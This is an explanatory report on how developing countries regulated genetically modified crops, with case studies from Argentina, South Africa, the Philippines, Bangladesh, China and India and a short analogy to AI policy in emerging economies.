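# GM crops in developing countries and what they imply for AI policy in emerging economies

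## What did developing countries have to decide about GM crops?

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant into which scientists have inserted genes in the laboratory, usually from another species. Conventional breeding recombines all the genes of two related parents, while genetic engineering, which dates from 1973, moves one chosen gene at a time, even from a bacterium. Companies field-tested the first GM crops in the early 1990s, and farmers in about half a dozen countries were planting them by 1996. Governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America then had to decide at the same time whether farmers could plant the seed, whether people could eat the harvest, whether traders could import GM grain, what property rights seed companies would have, and whether to spend public money on GM varieties of their own.

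### What the seeds offered a small farmer

Two traits, insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, dominated GM crops from the start. A Bt crop makes an insect-killing protein originally found in the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. Caterpillars that feed on the plant die, so the farmer buys less insecticide and spends fewer days spraying it. A herbicide-tolerant crop survives a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, so the farmer can spray the whole field after the crop has come up instead of ploughing or hoeing the weeds out.

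In *The Politics of Precaution* (2001), a study of Kenya, Brazil, India and China, the political scientist Robert Paarlberg cites estimates that weeds, insects and viral disease, the problems these traits addressed, often destroyed half or more of developing countries' potential harvest. Bt seed let a cotton grower with a hectare or two pay a higher price once, at sowing, instead of buying insecticide repeatedly and risking poisoning from spraying by hand. The gain from herbicide tolerance was harder to predict. American soybean farmers gained about $6 an acre after paying the seed company's "technology fee", with no change in yield. A family that weeds by hand has no herbicide bill to cut, so it gains by saving labour, which is worth a lot only where workers are scarce.

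Seed companies also put the new genes into crops that richer customers would pay for, namely the soybeans, maize and cotton grown by commercial farmers in the United States, Canada and Argentina, and not into cassava, millet or cowpeas. An African government in 2000 was therefore weighing seed designed for farmers elsewhere, along with what its own scientists might later do with the technique.

### The harms people feared

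An inserted gene makes the plant produce a protein that people may never have eaten and that could be toxic or cause allergies. Regulators can withdraw a harmful food from sale, but withdrawal can be difficult. American regulators had approved a Bt maize called StarLink only for animal feed because people digest its protein slowly, which would matter if the protein proved to be an allergen. In 2000, StarLink turned up in the human food supply and in shipments to Japan. By the time officials tried to withdraw it, it had mixed widely with other maize.

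Gene flow is the feared harm that best fits the word "irreversible". Pollen from a GM crop fertilises a wild relative or a neighbour's traditional variety, and the offspring carry the new gene. The gene then spreads or dies out on its own, and nobody can recall it. A weed that picked up herbicide tolerance this way would be harder to control. The risk depends heavily on where the crop is grown. Sweet potato has no wild relatives in Africa, as Paarlberg points out, and soybeans have none in the Americas, but maize originated in Mexico.

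Pests and weeds develop resistance through selection. When every plant in a field makes the Bt protein, susceptible insects die and the few resistant ones survive to breed. Repeated spraying with a single herbicide selects for resistant weeds in the same way. Farmers then lose a tool that had worked, and may not get it back for many seasons, if ever. Sprays on conventional crops also breed resistance, so the open question was how much faster it would develop with GM seed.

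Critics also feared dependence on seed companies. Poor farmers commonly save seed and swap it with neighbours, but the companies charged a fee for each purchase and in some cases bound buyers by contract not to replant. Public scientists faced a similar problem. The inventors of Golden Rice, a GM rice with added beta carotene to fight vitamin A deficiency, found that their work drew on 70 property rights held by 32 owners, although the four most important companies waived their royalties. A country can end this kind of dependence while conventional seed is still available. Burkina Faso's cotton companies planned to stop using Bt cotton by 2018 because their gins were getting less lint from it, according to *Diffusion of Genetically Modified Crop Technology*, a working paper by de Grazia, Rada and Graff for the United Nations' intellectual property agency.

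The biological harms were not necessarily likely. Crop plants rarely survive long without a farmer's care, and Paarlberg argues that the worst damage to farmland in poor countries has come from wild species that people moved from one region to another. His examples include *Spartina anglica*, a grass that China brought in from Europe in 1963–64 and that, he reports, wiped out more than 200 native species. The fears about GM crops look small beside this ordinary hazard, which governments had mostly ignored. But China introduced the grass deliberately, and nobody could reverse the introduction.

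### From laboratory to field

Scientists first develop a GM crop in the laboratory and closed greenhouse, where they insert the gene, pick out the plants in which it works and study the new protein. The next step is a field trial, an outdoor test on a small, isolated plot under a permit. In the United States, an applicant must list the new genes and their origin, explain the purpose of the test and describe the precautions against pollen and plants escaping. Trials then expand to many places and seasons. Most new American varieties, GM or not, go through 50 or more "site-years" (the number of sites times the number of years) before seed production. Commercial approval is the last step and lets farmers grow and sell the crop without trial conditions.

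In most countries an expert committee of scientists and officials assesses the application, and either decides or advises a minister who does. The committee can be overruled. India imposed a moratorium (a suspension of approvals) on Bt brinjal, or eggplant, after its committee had cleared the crop.

Countries also had to decide whether GM crops were safe to eat, usually through a different agency from the one that assessed environmental risk. According to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*, one body in Argentina assesses environmental risk, a second assesses food and feed safety, and a government office then considers the commercial consequences. Import approval is separate from approval for planting, because grain that goes straight to a mill or feedlot is far less likely to cross with other plants. Venezuela bans the planting of GM crops but buys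 GM soybeans and maize from Brazil, Argentina and the United States. De Grazia and colleagues found that 74 percent of all GM approvals from 1992 to 2024 were for import and 26 percent were for cultivation.

Rich countries added these steps to systems that already screened new plants. Many developing countries had no such systems, so they had to build their biosafety systems, the rules and checks that keep modified organisms from harming health or the environment, while the first applications were coming in.

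### Two places to start an assessment

Under "substantial equivalence", assessors compare a GM plant with its conventional counterpart for toxins, nutrients and known allergens. Where the two match, they treat the GM version as no riskier than the food people already eat, and they concentrate further tests on whatever differs, normally the new protein. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed the approach in 1993, and the UN's food and health agencies endorsed it in 1996. Its defenders point out that nobody can prove a food harmless, and that potatoes count as safe because people have eaten them for centuries. The US National Academy of Sciences had also concluded in 1987 that engineered organisms carry the same kinds of risk as unmodified ones. The main weakness of the approach is that it detects only the differences assessors think to measure.

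Under the precautionary principle, in the legal form that the 1992 Rio Earth Summit made popular, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. This wording permits caution without specifying how much. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the product. In June 1999 the European Council recommended something close to this for GM crops, with no new approvals while their effects on health or the environment remained uncertain. Europeans had little trust in official reassurance by then. British officials had insisted for a decade that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe, and in 1996 it became clear that eating it could kill. Since some uncertainty about a new crop always remains, the choice between the weak and strong versions decides many cases before regulators review the evidence on a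 particular crop.

Poor countries had reasons to choose either looser or stricter safety rules for GM crops. The development economist Michael Lipton asked in 1999 whether lower safety standards might be right for them, if GM crops saved many more lives than they took. But a country with few trained assessors may be unable to tell a demonstrated hazard from a hypothetical one, and Paarlberg grants that it might feel safer treating both as real.

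### What the Cartagena Protocol allows

International law came to allow both approaches. Under World Trade Organization rules, a country that restricts food or plant imports on safety grounds must base the restriction on a scientific risk assessment. If the evidence is insufficient, the country may restrict imports provisionally while it looks for more.

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000 and which took effect in 2003, goes further. Before the first shipment of a living GM organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting, the importing country can require the exporter to give notice, describe the organism in detail and pay for a risk assessment. Under Articles 10 and 11, the country can refuse the import despite "lack of scientific certainty due to insufficient relevant scientific information and knowledge". It must have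 a risk assessment, but it does not have to show that harm will occur. The rules for grain meant for food, feed or processing are lighter, mainly requiring labels and an entry in a shared international database.

Under Article 26, an importing country may also consider socio-economic effects on people's livelihoods, especially those of indigenous and local communities. These effects must arise from the crop's impact on biological diversity, and the decision must respect the country's other treaties. The article therefore gives little support to a government concerned only about seed prices.

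Unlike the trade rule, the Protocol does not require a country that refuses a GM crop because of uncertainty to seek the missing evidence. The United States and other exporters tried to add a clause giving trade law priority, but the European Union and most developing countries blocked it, and the preamble leaves unclear which takes precedence. In practice, a government had legal cover to refuse GM crops, and also to approve them, because the Protocol does not require any country to refuse.

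### A scale of policy stances

Paarlberg classified developing countries' policies on GM crops by whether they sped up or slowed the crops' spread. He classified policies on property rights, biosafety, trade, food safety and public research separately, and most countries' results differed from one area to another.

| Stance | Effect on GM crops | What it would mean in biosafety screening | Example, 1999–2001 |
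|---|---|---|---|
| Promotional | Speeds their spread | Token checks, or acceptance of another country's approval | China, in public research |
| Permissive | Neither speeds nor slows it | Case-by-case tests for demonstrated risks | Brazil, in food safety |
| Precautionary | Slows it without a ban | Case-by-case tests that also count unanswered scientific questions | Kenya, in biosafety |
| Preventive | Blocks it | No case-by-case test, because the GM method itself counts as the risk | India, in property rights over plants |

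Regulators at either end of the scale do no serious testing. A permissive country can still be strict if it holds GM and conventional crops to the same high standard. Policies are placed on the scale by their effects, whatever the motive. India's law to protect plant breeders had not passed parliament by 2000, partly because of the country's suspicion of international companies, and this still counts as preventive. Biosafety policy decided whether farmers got the seed. Of the four countries, only China had a permissive biosafety policy, and only China had approved any planting by mid-2001.

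### Who grows GM crops now

In 2000 the United States, Argentina and Canada planted more than 98 percent of the world's GM crops. The world total reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data* (2026), and more than half of that area is now in developing countries. AgbioInvestor's *Global GM Crop Area Review* (2024), which covers 2023, has the fullest country list for most developing countries.

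| Country | Million hectares | Year | Main GM crops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 70 | 2025 | Soybean, maize, cotton | AgriBusiness Global |
| Argentina | 23.8 | 2024 | Soybean, maize, cotton | Plantae |
| India | 12.1 | 2023 | Cotton | AgbioInvestor |
| Paraguay | 4.3 | 2023 | Soybean | AgbioInvestor |
| South Africa | 3.3 | 2023 | Maize, soybean, cotton | AgbioInvestor |
| China | 2.8 | 2023 | Cotton | AgbioInvestor |
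| Pakistan | 2.3 | 2023 | Cotton | AgbioInvestor |
| Bolivia | 1.5 | 2023 | Soybean | AgbioInvestor |
| Philippines | 0.7 | 2024 | Maize | ISAAA (2026) |

China's figure is already out of date, because its GM area grew by 79 percent in 2025 as GM maize and soybeans went on sale. Vietnam, Indonesia, Bangladesh and Nigeria grow smaller areas of GM crops. Ethiopia approved its first GM food crop in 2025, and Ghana began growing GM cowpeas. Other countries still reject GM crops. Peru's moratorium runs to 2035, and Ecuador's constitution has declared the country free of them since 2008.

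Many published figures on GM crops come from ISAAA, a non-profit organisation that promotes the technology. It launched its *Global Status of Commercialized Biotech/GM Crops* (2026) in Manila with Bayer's Philippine crop business and an industry association. Its world total for 2024, quoted in Human Progress' *The Global Proliferation of GM Crops*, is 218.7 million hectares, while AgbioInvestor's *Total GM Crop Areas Increased in 2024* gives 209.8 million. About half of the gap comes from the United States, where ISAAA (2026) has 79.9 million hectares and AgbioInvestor 75.4 million. De Grazia and colleagues compared the two data sets country by country and found that they largely agree. Where they differed on Canadian soybeans, the national statistics office's figure was much closer to AgbioInvestor's. AgbioInvestor is an agribusiness consultancy, so it is not an outsider either, but it relies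 at least partly on US government statistics for more than half of its countries. ISAAA's numbers look somewhat high, but both sources put more than half of the world's GM crop area in developing countries. ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) gives them 57 percent of the 2024 area, and the eight developing countries in AgbioInvestor's top ten for 2023 had 56 percent by themselves.

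That majority is weaker evidence of smallholder adoption than it seems, because Brazil and Argentina, where big commercial farms grow soybeans and maize for export, held more than three quarters of those eight countries' hectares. Inf'OGM, a French organisation critical of GM crops, calculates that Brazil alone accounted for 91 percent of the world's growth in GM area between 2018 and 2024. Soybean, maize, cotton and canola cover 99 percent of the total GM area. GM rice covered about 50,000 hectares in 2023, and the area of GM brinjal was negligible.

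### Why set AI beside GM crops

Many of the same governments now have to decide about advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents that developers build on them to carry out tasks. Some of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download, copy and run their trained parameters. The dangers that matter most here are severe harms, meaning damage on the scale of mass casualties, the failure of essential services or the loss of human control over AI systems. Emerging economies, the low- and middle-income countries seeking fast growth, are in roughly the position they were in with GM seed in the late 1990s. Except for China, they mostly use technology that foreign companies build, and they hope it will raise incomes soon. Rich countries disagree about how to regulate it, and few poorer countries have the staff to test it themselves. Some steps are also hard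 to reverse, since recalling a model's weights after people have copied them is about as hard as recalling a gene that has spread to a wild plant. The comparison is only partial, because severe harm from AI could be far larger than anything most critics feared from Bt cotton, and it could begin in a different country from the one that suffers it.

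## Why did some governments approve GM crops early?

When the first GM seed went on sale, farmers in dozens of countries were already growing soybeans, maize and cotton, and Paarlberg points out that many of them faced pests similar to those on American farms. The seed would have been useful to them, but few governments let them buy it. Argentina, South Africa and China had each approved a GM crop by 1997. The Philippines followed in 2002 and Bangladesh in 2013. The usual explanations for early approval are that the crop earned export income, people did not eat it, the country's own public scientists had developed it, or a mistake would have done politicians little harm. Some of these five governments also stalled other GM crops, so we can test the explanations by comparing crops within a country as well as by comparing countries.

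### Argentina's soybeans and their buyers

Soybean was practically unknown in Argentina in the 1960s and never became part of the national diet, so, as the OECD notes, it could expand only through exports. The crop still depends on them. The US agriculture department's *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual* (2025) puts Argentina's exports for the 2024/25 season at 7.3 million tonnes of whole beans, 27 million tonnes of meal and 5.3 million tonnes of oil.

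Argentina's government set up an expert advisory committee, CONABIA, in 1991, before any GM crop was on sale. Its members include geneticists, plant physiologists and agronomists, and its main task, according to USDA, is to assess how a GM organism might affect the environment. The agriculture secretariat approved Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybean on CONABIA's advice in 1996. By 2000, GM varieties covered 95 percent of Argentina's soybean area, compared with 54 percent in the United States. The seed let farmers grow soybeans straight after wheat on land that had previously grown one crop a year. It was also cheap, because Monsanto held no patent on the gene in Argentina and the law let farmers replant what they had harvested.

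Foreign customers could have stopped this, but the European Union cleared the same soybean for import in 1996. After European approvals stopped a few years later, Argentina generally approved only GM crops that Europe already accepted, a practice that lasted until about 2012. Since 2011, Argentina has based approval on separate opinions from its three assessors, including the office that weighs the effect on markets.

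Drought-tolerant wheat was a test of the markets opinion. The Argentine company INDEAR had developed HB4, a wheat that also survives the weedkiller glufosinate. The food safety agency had no scientific objection in 2016, and CONABIA concluded that the risks of growing HB4 on a large scale would not differ significantly from those of ordinary wheat. The markets office warned that Brazil, the main foreign buyer of Argentine wheat, had not approved it. In October 2020, the order *Autoriza comercialización trigo solicitada por la firma INDEAR S.A* (Ministerio de Agricultura, Ganadería y Pesca, 2020) authorised HB4 but barred the company from selling it until Brazil permitted imports.

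Grain traders thought Brazil's consent was too little protection. Bolsa de Comercio de Rosario (2021), the grain exchange in Argentina's main export hub, objected that Brazil took only 45 percent of the country's wheat exports and that a permit from Brasília would not oblige anyone to buy. Brazil's milling association had just announced that 90 percent of mills were prepared to stop their purchases. Brazilian regulators still cleared HB4 flour in November 2021, and in May 2022 the Argentine ministry accepted this as meeting its condition (Ministerio de Agricultura, Ganadería y Pesca, *Resolución 27/2022*, 2022). El Cronista reported that Brazil later let its own farmers plant the wheat too. The condition had kept HB4 off the market for 19 months, although Argentina's own assessors had no remaining doubts about its safety.

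Argentina had imposed the same kind of condition on a soybean from the Chinese company Dabeinong. According to AgbioInvestor's *Argentina Approves DBN's HT Soybean Trait* (2019), Argentine farmers could not plant it until China approved imports, which gave the Chinese government a veto over its planting in Argentina. Export demand can also favour conventional seed. In November 2026, a third of the soybean varieties awaiting registration in Argentina were not GM, and Preciado Patiño (2026), in *Sorpresa semillera*, suggests that American buyers seeking non-GM beans may be one reason.

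### South Africa, where the law came after the crop

South Africa approved its first GM crops before its GM law took effect. A committee of scientists had advised the government on genetic experiments since 1979, and officials approved Monsanto's Bt cotton and Bt maize on its advice in 1997. Parliament passed the Genetically Modified Organisms Act that year, and it took effect in 1999. Under the Act, an Executive Council of officials from several ministries makes the decision, with advice from a scientific committee. Opponents can appeal to the agriculture minister.

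In South Africa, large commercial growers wanted GM seed, and so did some smallholders, notably the cotton farmers of the Makhathini Flats in KwaZulu-Natal. In 2001 farmers also began planting Bt white maize, which South Africans eat as porridge every day. No other country had yet let its farmers grow a GM staple for people to eat directly. Organised opposition was small and had little information. The campaign group Biowatch had to sue to see the permit files, and it won access to most of them in 2005.

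A court eventually overturned one approval. Drought is a serious threat to South African maize, and DW reported that the area under GM maize fell from 3 million to 2.3 million hectares in the drought of 2015. That year the Executive Council approved a Monsanto maize designed to lose less of its yield in drought. Another campaign group, the African Centre for Biodiversity, lost an appeal to the minister and then a case in the High Court. In October 2024 the Supreme Court of Appeal set the approval aside, finding that the authorities had not properly considered whether the maize needed an environmental impact assessment and had neglected the precautionary principle. The court did not find that the maize was harmful, and the ruling did not affect the other GM maize grown in South Africa.

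### Maize in the Philippines

Indonesia let farmers in South Sulawesi plant Bt cotton in 2001, but sales there ended within about two years. The Philippine agriculture department issued rules for GM plants in 2002 and approved Monsanto's Bt maize that December. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) calls the Philippines the first country in Southeast Asia to commercialise a GM crop, though its approval was only the first that lasted.

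Maize growers in the Philippines wanted protection from the Asian corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalk. Most GM maize there is yellow maize, which is fed to pigs and poultry, while people who eat maize as a staple mostly eat white varieties. In 2003, opponents went on hunger strike outside the agriculture department to demand a moratorium, but the government refused. The GM maize area rose from 10,600 hectares that year to 709,000 by February 2024, according to Inquirer's *Legal obstacles hamper adoption of genetically modified crops in PH* (2024), even though Bt seed costs about twice as much as conventional hybrid seed. Courts have since halted GM rice and brinjal, but farmers still grow the maize. By the time the courts became active, hundreds of thousands of households depended on it, and a ban would have taken it away from them.

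### Twenty farmers in Bangladesh

Brinjal growers in Bangladesh lose much of their crop to a caterpillar, the fruit and shoot borer, and spray insecticide many times a season to control it. The Bangladesh Agricultural Research Institute, a government body, bred a Bt gene from the Indian seed company Mahyco into local varieties, with American aid money and help from Cornell University. The institute itself applied for approval, and in October 2013 the National Committee on Biosafety, which sits under the environment ministry, cleared four varieties. India had put a moratorium on brinjal with the same gene three years earlier.

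The agriculture minister, Matia Chowdhury, publicly argued for Bt brinjal and in January 2014 handed seedlings to the first 20 farmers. The varieties breed true, so farmers could save and replant the seed. This weakened the charge that the crop would make them dependent on a company, though campaigners replied that foreign firms still controlled the gene. Starting with so few farmers gave the government a season or two of results before many families had the crop, and it could have ended the programme easily. By 2018, about 27,000 farmers were growing Bt brinjal.

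Rice went differently. Bangladesh's rice institute applied to release Golden Rice in 2017, and seven years later the biosafety committee had still not decided.

### China's long pause

Chinese farmers were growing GM tobacco in 1992, before farmers anywhere else had a commercial GM crop. The government stopped it in the mid-1990s for trade reasons, according to *Is Biotechnology in China's Future?* by Gale, Lin and colleagues. Cotton was more urgent because insecticide-resistant bollworms had devastated the crop in the early 1990s, and the government approved both Monsanto's Bt cotton and a rival version from the Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences. China was also spending heavily on its own plant science and accounted for about a tenth of the world's public spending on agricultural research. By 1999 officials had released two GM cottons, a tomato and a sweet pepper, and 16 GM rice varieties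 were in trials or waiting for release.

GM rice came closest to commercial planting in 2009, when China's agriculture ministry issued safety certificates for two Bt rice lines from Huazhong Agricultural University and for a GM maize intended for animal feed. Before anyone can sell seed, officials must also register the variety and license the seed producers, and they never registered a GM rice. The ministry renewed the certificates when they expired in 2014, but planting the rice remained illegal.

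The rules then became vaguer. In 2016 the government removed the time limits for approvals and added economic and social factors to the process, according to the trade news service eFeedLink (2016). President Xi Jinping had said that foreign companies must not be allowed to "dominate the agricultural biotechnology product market". When foreign companies asked to apply to grow their crops in China, officials said investment rules prohibited it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA's GAIN report* (2017). The government also promised in 2016 to bring new domestic GM crops to market by 2020. At the end of 2017, however, the US agriculture department reported that China had still approved no major GM food or feed crop for planting, according to a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *USDA Issues Annual Agricultural Biotechnology Report for China*. Some farmers with pest problems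 did not wait for approval, and reports of illegal Bt maize and rice became more common.

The Chinese government changed its mind mainly because it was worried about supply. China imports more than 100 million tonnes of maize and soybeans a year, most of it GM and much of it from the United States. ThePrint lists trade tensions, erratic weather and the war in Ukraine, a major maize exporter, among the reasons for official concern, and reports that Beijing had certified 14 GM maize types as safe since 2019. At the end of 2023 the government registered the first GM maize and soybean varieties for sale. The main developers were domestic seed companies, which the state had promised to support in a 2021 action plan, according to South China Morning Post's *China adopts GM technology for corn, soybeans in major food security manoeuvre*. Dabeinong told investors that 133 of the 219 GM maize varieties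 registered by November 2026 carried its genes, according to National Business Daily's *大北农：全国累计通过审定的转基因玉米品种中，使用公司性状的品种占比约60.73%* (2026).

Officials still controlled the pace of planting. Chu and Cao (2025), in *China ramps up GM corn planting*, reported that seed companies had a glut of seed because the state tightly managed sales and planting. Farmers were also wary. In some trial regions in 2022 and 2023, GM maize yielded 10 to 20 percent less than expected because companies had rushed out seed that did not suit local conditions, and nobody published the results. The article's industry sources nevertheless expected the GM maize area to grow from about 670,000 hectares in 2024 to between 2.7 and 3.3 million in 2025.

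The latest figure for GM maize in China is 3.79 million hectares, about 8 percent of the country's maize land. It comes from the research agency BMI, quoted in the Indian newspaper BusinessLine's *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026). BMI gives no year, but the figure is slightly above the forecast for 2025, so it probably refers to 2025 or 2026. GM soybeans covered only 68,700 hectares. Planting more of them would do little to cut the import bill. Agricultural Policy Review's *How Will China's Genetically Modified Soybean Adoption Impact the Soybean Market?* estimates that using them on all of China's soybean land would add one or two million tonnes a year. The main limit is land, because other crops compete for it.

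### Which explanation fits?

Nine decisions from the five countries give the four explanations something to fail on.

| Crop and year of decision | Mainly for export? | Do people eat it directly? | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, soybean, 1996 | Yes | No | Foreign company | Planted at once |
| Argentina, HB4 wheat, 2020 | Yes | Yes, as flour | Domestic company | Sale barred until 2022 |
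| South Africa, cotton, 1997 | No | No | Foreign company | Planted at once |
| South Africa, white maize, 2001 | No | Yes, a staple | Foreign company | Planted at once |
| Philippines, yellow maize, 2002 | No | Little | Foreign company | Planted at once |
| Bangladesh, brinjal, 2013 | No | Yes | Public institute, Indian company's gene | Planted, first by 20 farmers |
| China, cotton, 1996–97 | No | No | Foreign company and public institute | Planted at once |
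| China, rice, 2009 | No | Yes, a staple | Public university | Never legally planted |
| China, maize, 2023 | No | Little | Mostly domestic companies | Planted under state control |

Export interests explain Argentina's approval of GM soybeans but none of the other approvals. Trade mattered more as a reason to hold back. Foreign buyers' objections, actual or expected, delayed HB4 wheat and ended China's GM tobacco. Countries that export little of a crop do not have this worry, which may have helped GM maize win approval in the Philippines and GM brinjal in Bangladesh.

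The order of events better fits the idea that governments approve non-food crops first. Cotton, animal feed and beans for crushing make up most of the early approvals. But China released a tomato and a sweet pepper in the 1990s and, as Genetic Literacy Project's *China announces plans to grow more varieties, increase acreage of GMO crops* notes, a papaya in 2006, so being a food did not by itself prevent approval. Governments seem to have been most reluctant to approve staples that people eat every day, given what happened to rice in China and Bangladesh. South Africa's white maize is the exception. It may have passed easily because farmers had already grown yellow maize with the same gene for three seasons, which left the council little new to assess.

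Having a public developer helped in Bangladesh, where a minister could present the crop as the country's own. It was not required, since Argentina, South Africa, the Philippines and China all approved Monsanto's seed. It also did not guarantee that a crop could be grown, since China let nobody plant the Bt rice that one of its public universities had developed. The developer's nationality came to matter in China once the state had decided to keep foreign firms out of food and feed crops, and approval then had to wait for domestic companies to catch up.

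The political risk of a mistake is harder to test as an explanation, because in hindsight any stalled crop can seem to have been politically dangerous to approve. China offers the fairest check because the government changed course on food and feed crops while the basic technology, Bt and herbicide tolerance, stayed much the same. In 2009 most Chinese people ate rice daily, and a year earlier milk contaminated with melamine had made some 300,000 infants ill. Officials who approved GM rice risked being blamed for the next scandal, whereas they risked nothing by delaying, and after 2016 they had no deadline for a decision. By 2023 dependence on American and Ukrainian grain had made delay look risky too, and the government went ahead with GM maize for feed, but not with GM rice.

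Political risk also helps explain Bangladesh's approach, where the minister took the blame in advance and kept the first planting small. It explains less about South Africa, where the government put a GM staple on the market with little sign of worry. Weak opposition and a committee of scientists already used to approving applications probably mattered more there. Most of the other governments also had an assessment body before the decisive application arrived. In every country except Bangladesh, that body answered largely to the agriculture ministry, whose job was to raise harvests.

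## Why has India approved GM cotton but no GM food crop?

Indian farmers were growing Bt cotton before their government allowed it. In 2001 bollworms ruined much of the cotton in the western state of Gujarat but left some fields almost untouched. Farmers had planted those fields with Navbharat 151, a hybrid from a small seed company in Ahmedabad. Tests showed that the hybrid, which covered roughly 10,000 hectares, contained the Bt gene that Monsanto and its Indian partner Mahyco were still trying to get approved. The national committee for GM organisms ordered the crop destroyed, but farmers refused to give it up and state officials did little to enforce the order. A few months later the committee cleared Mahyco's own Bt cotton, in an approval dated 5 April 2002.

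Mahyco had been running trials for years, so the approval might have come anyway. By then, though, refusing it would have meant policing thousands of farmers who had seen the seed work. Bt cotton covered 50,000 hectares in 2002 and more than 8 million in 2009, according to the six Indian academies' *Inter-Academy Report on GM Crops* (2010). Opponents lost an appeal against the approval in 2003, and their further appeal was still before the Supreme Court in 2024.

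It also helped that people do not eat cotton directly, although mills press its seed for cooking oil, so the academies list it among the GM crops that enter food. Since approving GM cotton, India has twice come close to letting farmers grow a GM food crop, with brinjal in 2009 and mustard in 2022.

### The committee that decides

The Genetic Engineering Approval Committee (GEAC), part of the environment ministry, was set up in 1990. Rules issued in 1989 forbid anyone to import, make or use a GM organism without GEAC's approval. The Supreme Court of India's *Gene Campaign & Anr. v. Union of India & Ors* (2024) describes how the committee works. Its members are officials from several departments and three outside experts. It can grant approval for no more than four years at a time, attach conditions to it, and revoke it. A separate committee reviews laboratory work and early trials before an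 application reaches GEAC.

The GEAC has no laboratory. The company or institute that wants approval carries out the safety studies or pays others to do them, and the committee reviews the results. For Bt brinjal, Mahyco did some of the studies itself, and accredited laboratories and public institutions did others. The Expert Committee (EC-II) (2009), which reviewed the crop for the GEAC, defended this arrangement and argued that it is normal practice for medicines. India's drug controller and the head of its medical research council both recommended independent tests for long-term toxicity, saying that drug regulators do not rely on the developer's data alone.

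### Two reviews of Bt brinjal

Brinjal is mostly a smallholder's crop in India. According to the estimate that the Expert Committee (EC-II) used, the fruit and shoot borer can destroy 60 to 70 percent of the yield even after repeated spraying. Farmers in the large trials spent an average of 5,952 rupees an acre on controlling the pest. Mahyco began developing a resistant plant in 2000, and two public agricultural universities bred the resistance gene into local varieties.

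The first expert review, led by Deepak Pental, the vice-chancellor of Delhi University, recommended larger trials in 2007 and asked for some safety studies to confirm Mahyco's results. The Indian Institute of Vegetable Research supervised those trials for two seasons. The GEAC then appointed a sixteen-member committee for a second review. It met twice in the summer of 2009 and reported that October.

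The second review found that the Bt protein broke down within 30 seconds in simulated digestive fluid and was undetectable in cooked brinjal. The crop crossed with only one wild relative, and only when researchers pollinated it by hand. Gilles-Éric Séralini, a French biologist who opposed the crop, objected that no feeding study had lasted more than 90 days. The reviewers replied that 90 days was enough under international guidance, and that longer studies were necessary only if shorter ones had found toxic effects. Séralini had also pointed to goats that ate less hay in the eleventh week of one study. The reviewers traced the drop to a single male and attributed it to normal variation. They concluded that the crop was safe to release and that no further studies were necessary.

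The reviewers were not well placed to persuade doubters, because several were judging their own institutions' work or a technology they were developing themselves. Their chairman was also co-chairman of the GEAC. The members included the director of the vegetable institute that had run the large trials and the head of a public laboratory that had developed its own Bt brinjal. These ties do not show that the findings were wrong.

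On 14 October 2009 the GEAC accepted the review. It then passed its recommendation to the government for a final view, because the decision had "very important policy implication at the national level". The trade magazine BioSpectrum argued that the GEAC's decision on crops was legally final. The referral let the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, decide the matter himself.

### The minister's reasons

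Ramesh immediately published the second review and invited comments. In January and February 2010 he held public meetings in seven cities, which almost 8,000 people attended. He also wrote to the chief ministers of the main brinjal-growing states. None of the states that replied in writing wanted the crop released at that point, and Kerala asked for a national moratorium of at least fifty years.

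Environment minister Jairam Ramesh announced a moratorium on Bt brinjal, a genetically modified eggplant, on 9 February 2010. Outlook India reprinted his explanation as *Decision On Commercialisation Of Bt-Brinjal*. Much of his case concerned testing. He wrote that the developers had done the tests themselves, and that the lack of independent testing raised doubts he could not ignore. M. S. Swaminathan, the scientist most associated with India's Green Revolution, had advised him to commission studies of long-term toxicity before any release because Indians eat brinjal so often.

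Ramesh also worried that Bt brinjal could reduce the crop's diversity. Brinjal originated in India, the national gene bank held 3,951 collections of it, and Bt seed had already displaced most other cotton. He acknowledged that public feeling about Monsanto, which owned 26 percent of Mahyco, strongly influenced opinion of Bt brinjal, and he regretted that India had no large public programme to compete with the company. He also saw no urgency, because nearly 600,000 farmers in Andhra Pradesh were already farming without chemical pesticides, he wrote, whereas Bt crops only reduced spraying.

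Parts of Ramesh's argument were wrong. Public institutions had done some of the tests, and the vegetable institute had supervised the largest trials. He called Bt brinjal the first GM vegetable introduced anywhere in the world, but China had released a GM tomato and a GM sweet pepper in the 1990s. His point that scientists disagreed was stronger. David Andow of the University of Minnesota told him that the second review gave grounds to question whether the environmental assessment was adequate, but not to conclude that it was wrong. Keshav Kranthi, who ran the state cotton research institute and supported Bt brinjal, pointed out that the only data on how susceptible the borer was to Bt came from Mahyco. He also thought Mahyco's plan for delaying resistance was too simple. It set aside 5 percent of the crop as ordinary brinjal so that some susceptible insects would survive.

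M. Vijayan, the president of the Indian National Science Academy, had suggested releasing the crop in limited areas, with labelling, as a compromise. Ramesh replied that nobody could keep such a crop separate in India's markets. Four years later, Bangladesh released a crop with the same gene in much the way Vijayan had suggested.

The moratorium would last until independent studies had established the crop's safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". Ramesh set no date for a new decision and did not say which studies would be enough or who would pay for them. He asked the GEAC to draw up the tests in consultation with a list of scientists that included P. M. Bhargava, the committee's fiercest critic, and G. Padmanabhan, who had urged him to approve the crop. He also changed the word "Approval" in the committee's name to "Appraisal". Two weeks later, the government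 told parliament that the moratorium covered only Mahyco's brinjal and no other GM food crop (Lok Sabha, *Cultivation of Bt Brinjal*, 2010).

### The scientists who disagreed

C. Kameswara Rao, of a foundation that promotes biotechnology, accused Ramesh of bias and of ignoring the evidence. P. Balasubramanian, a former director at one of the universities that had bred the Bt varieties, told BioSpectrum that real brinjal growers had stayed away from the hearings and that activists had spoken in their place. He also said that neither the GEAC nor the ministry had ever made clear who would make the final decision.

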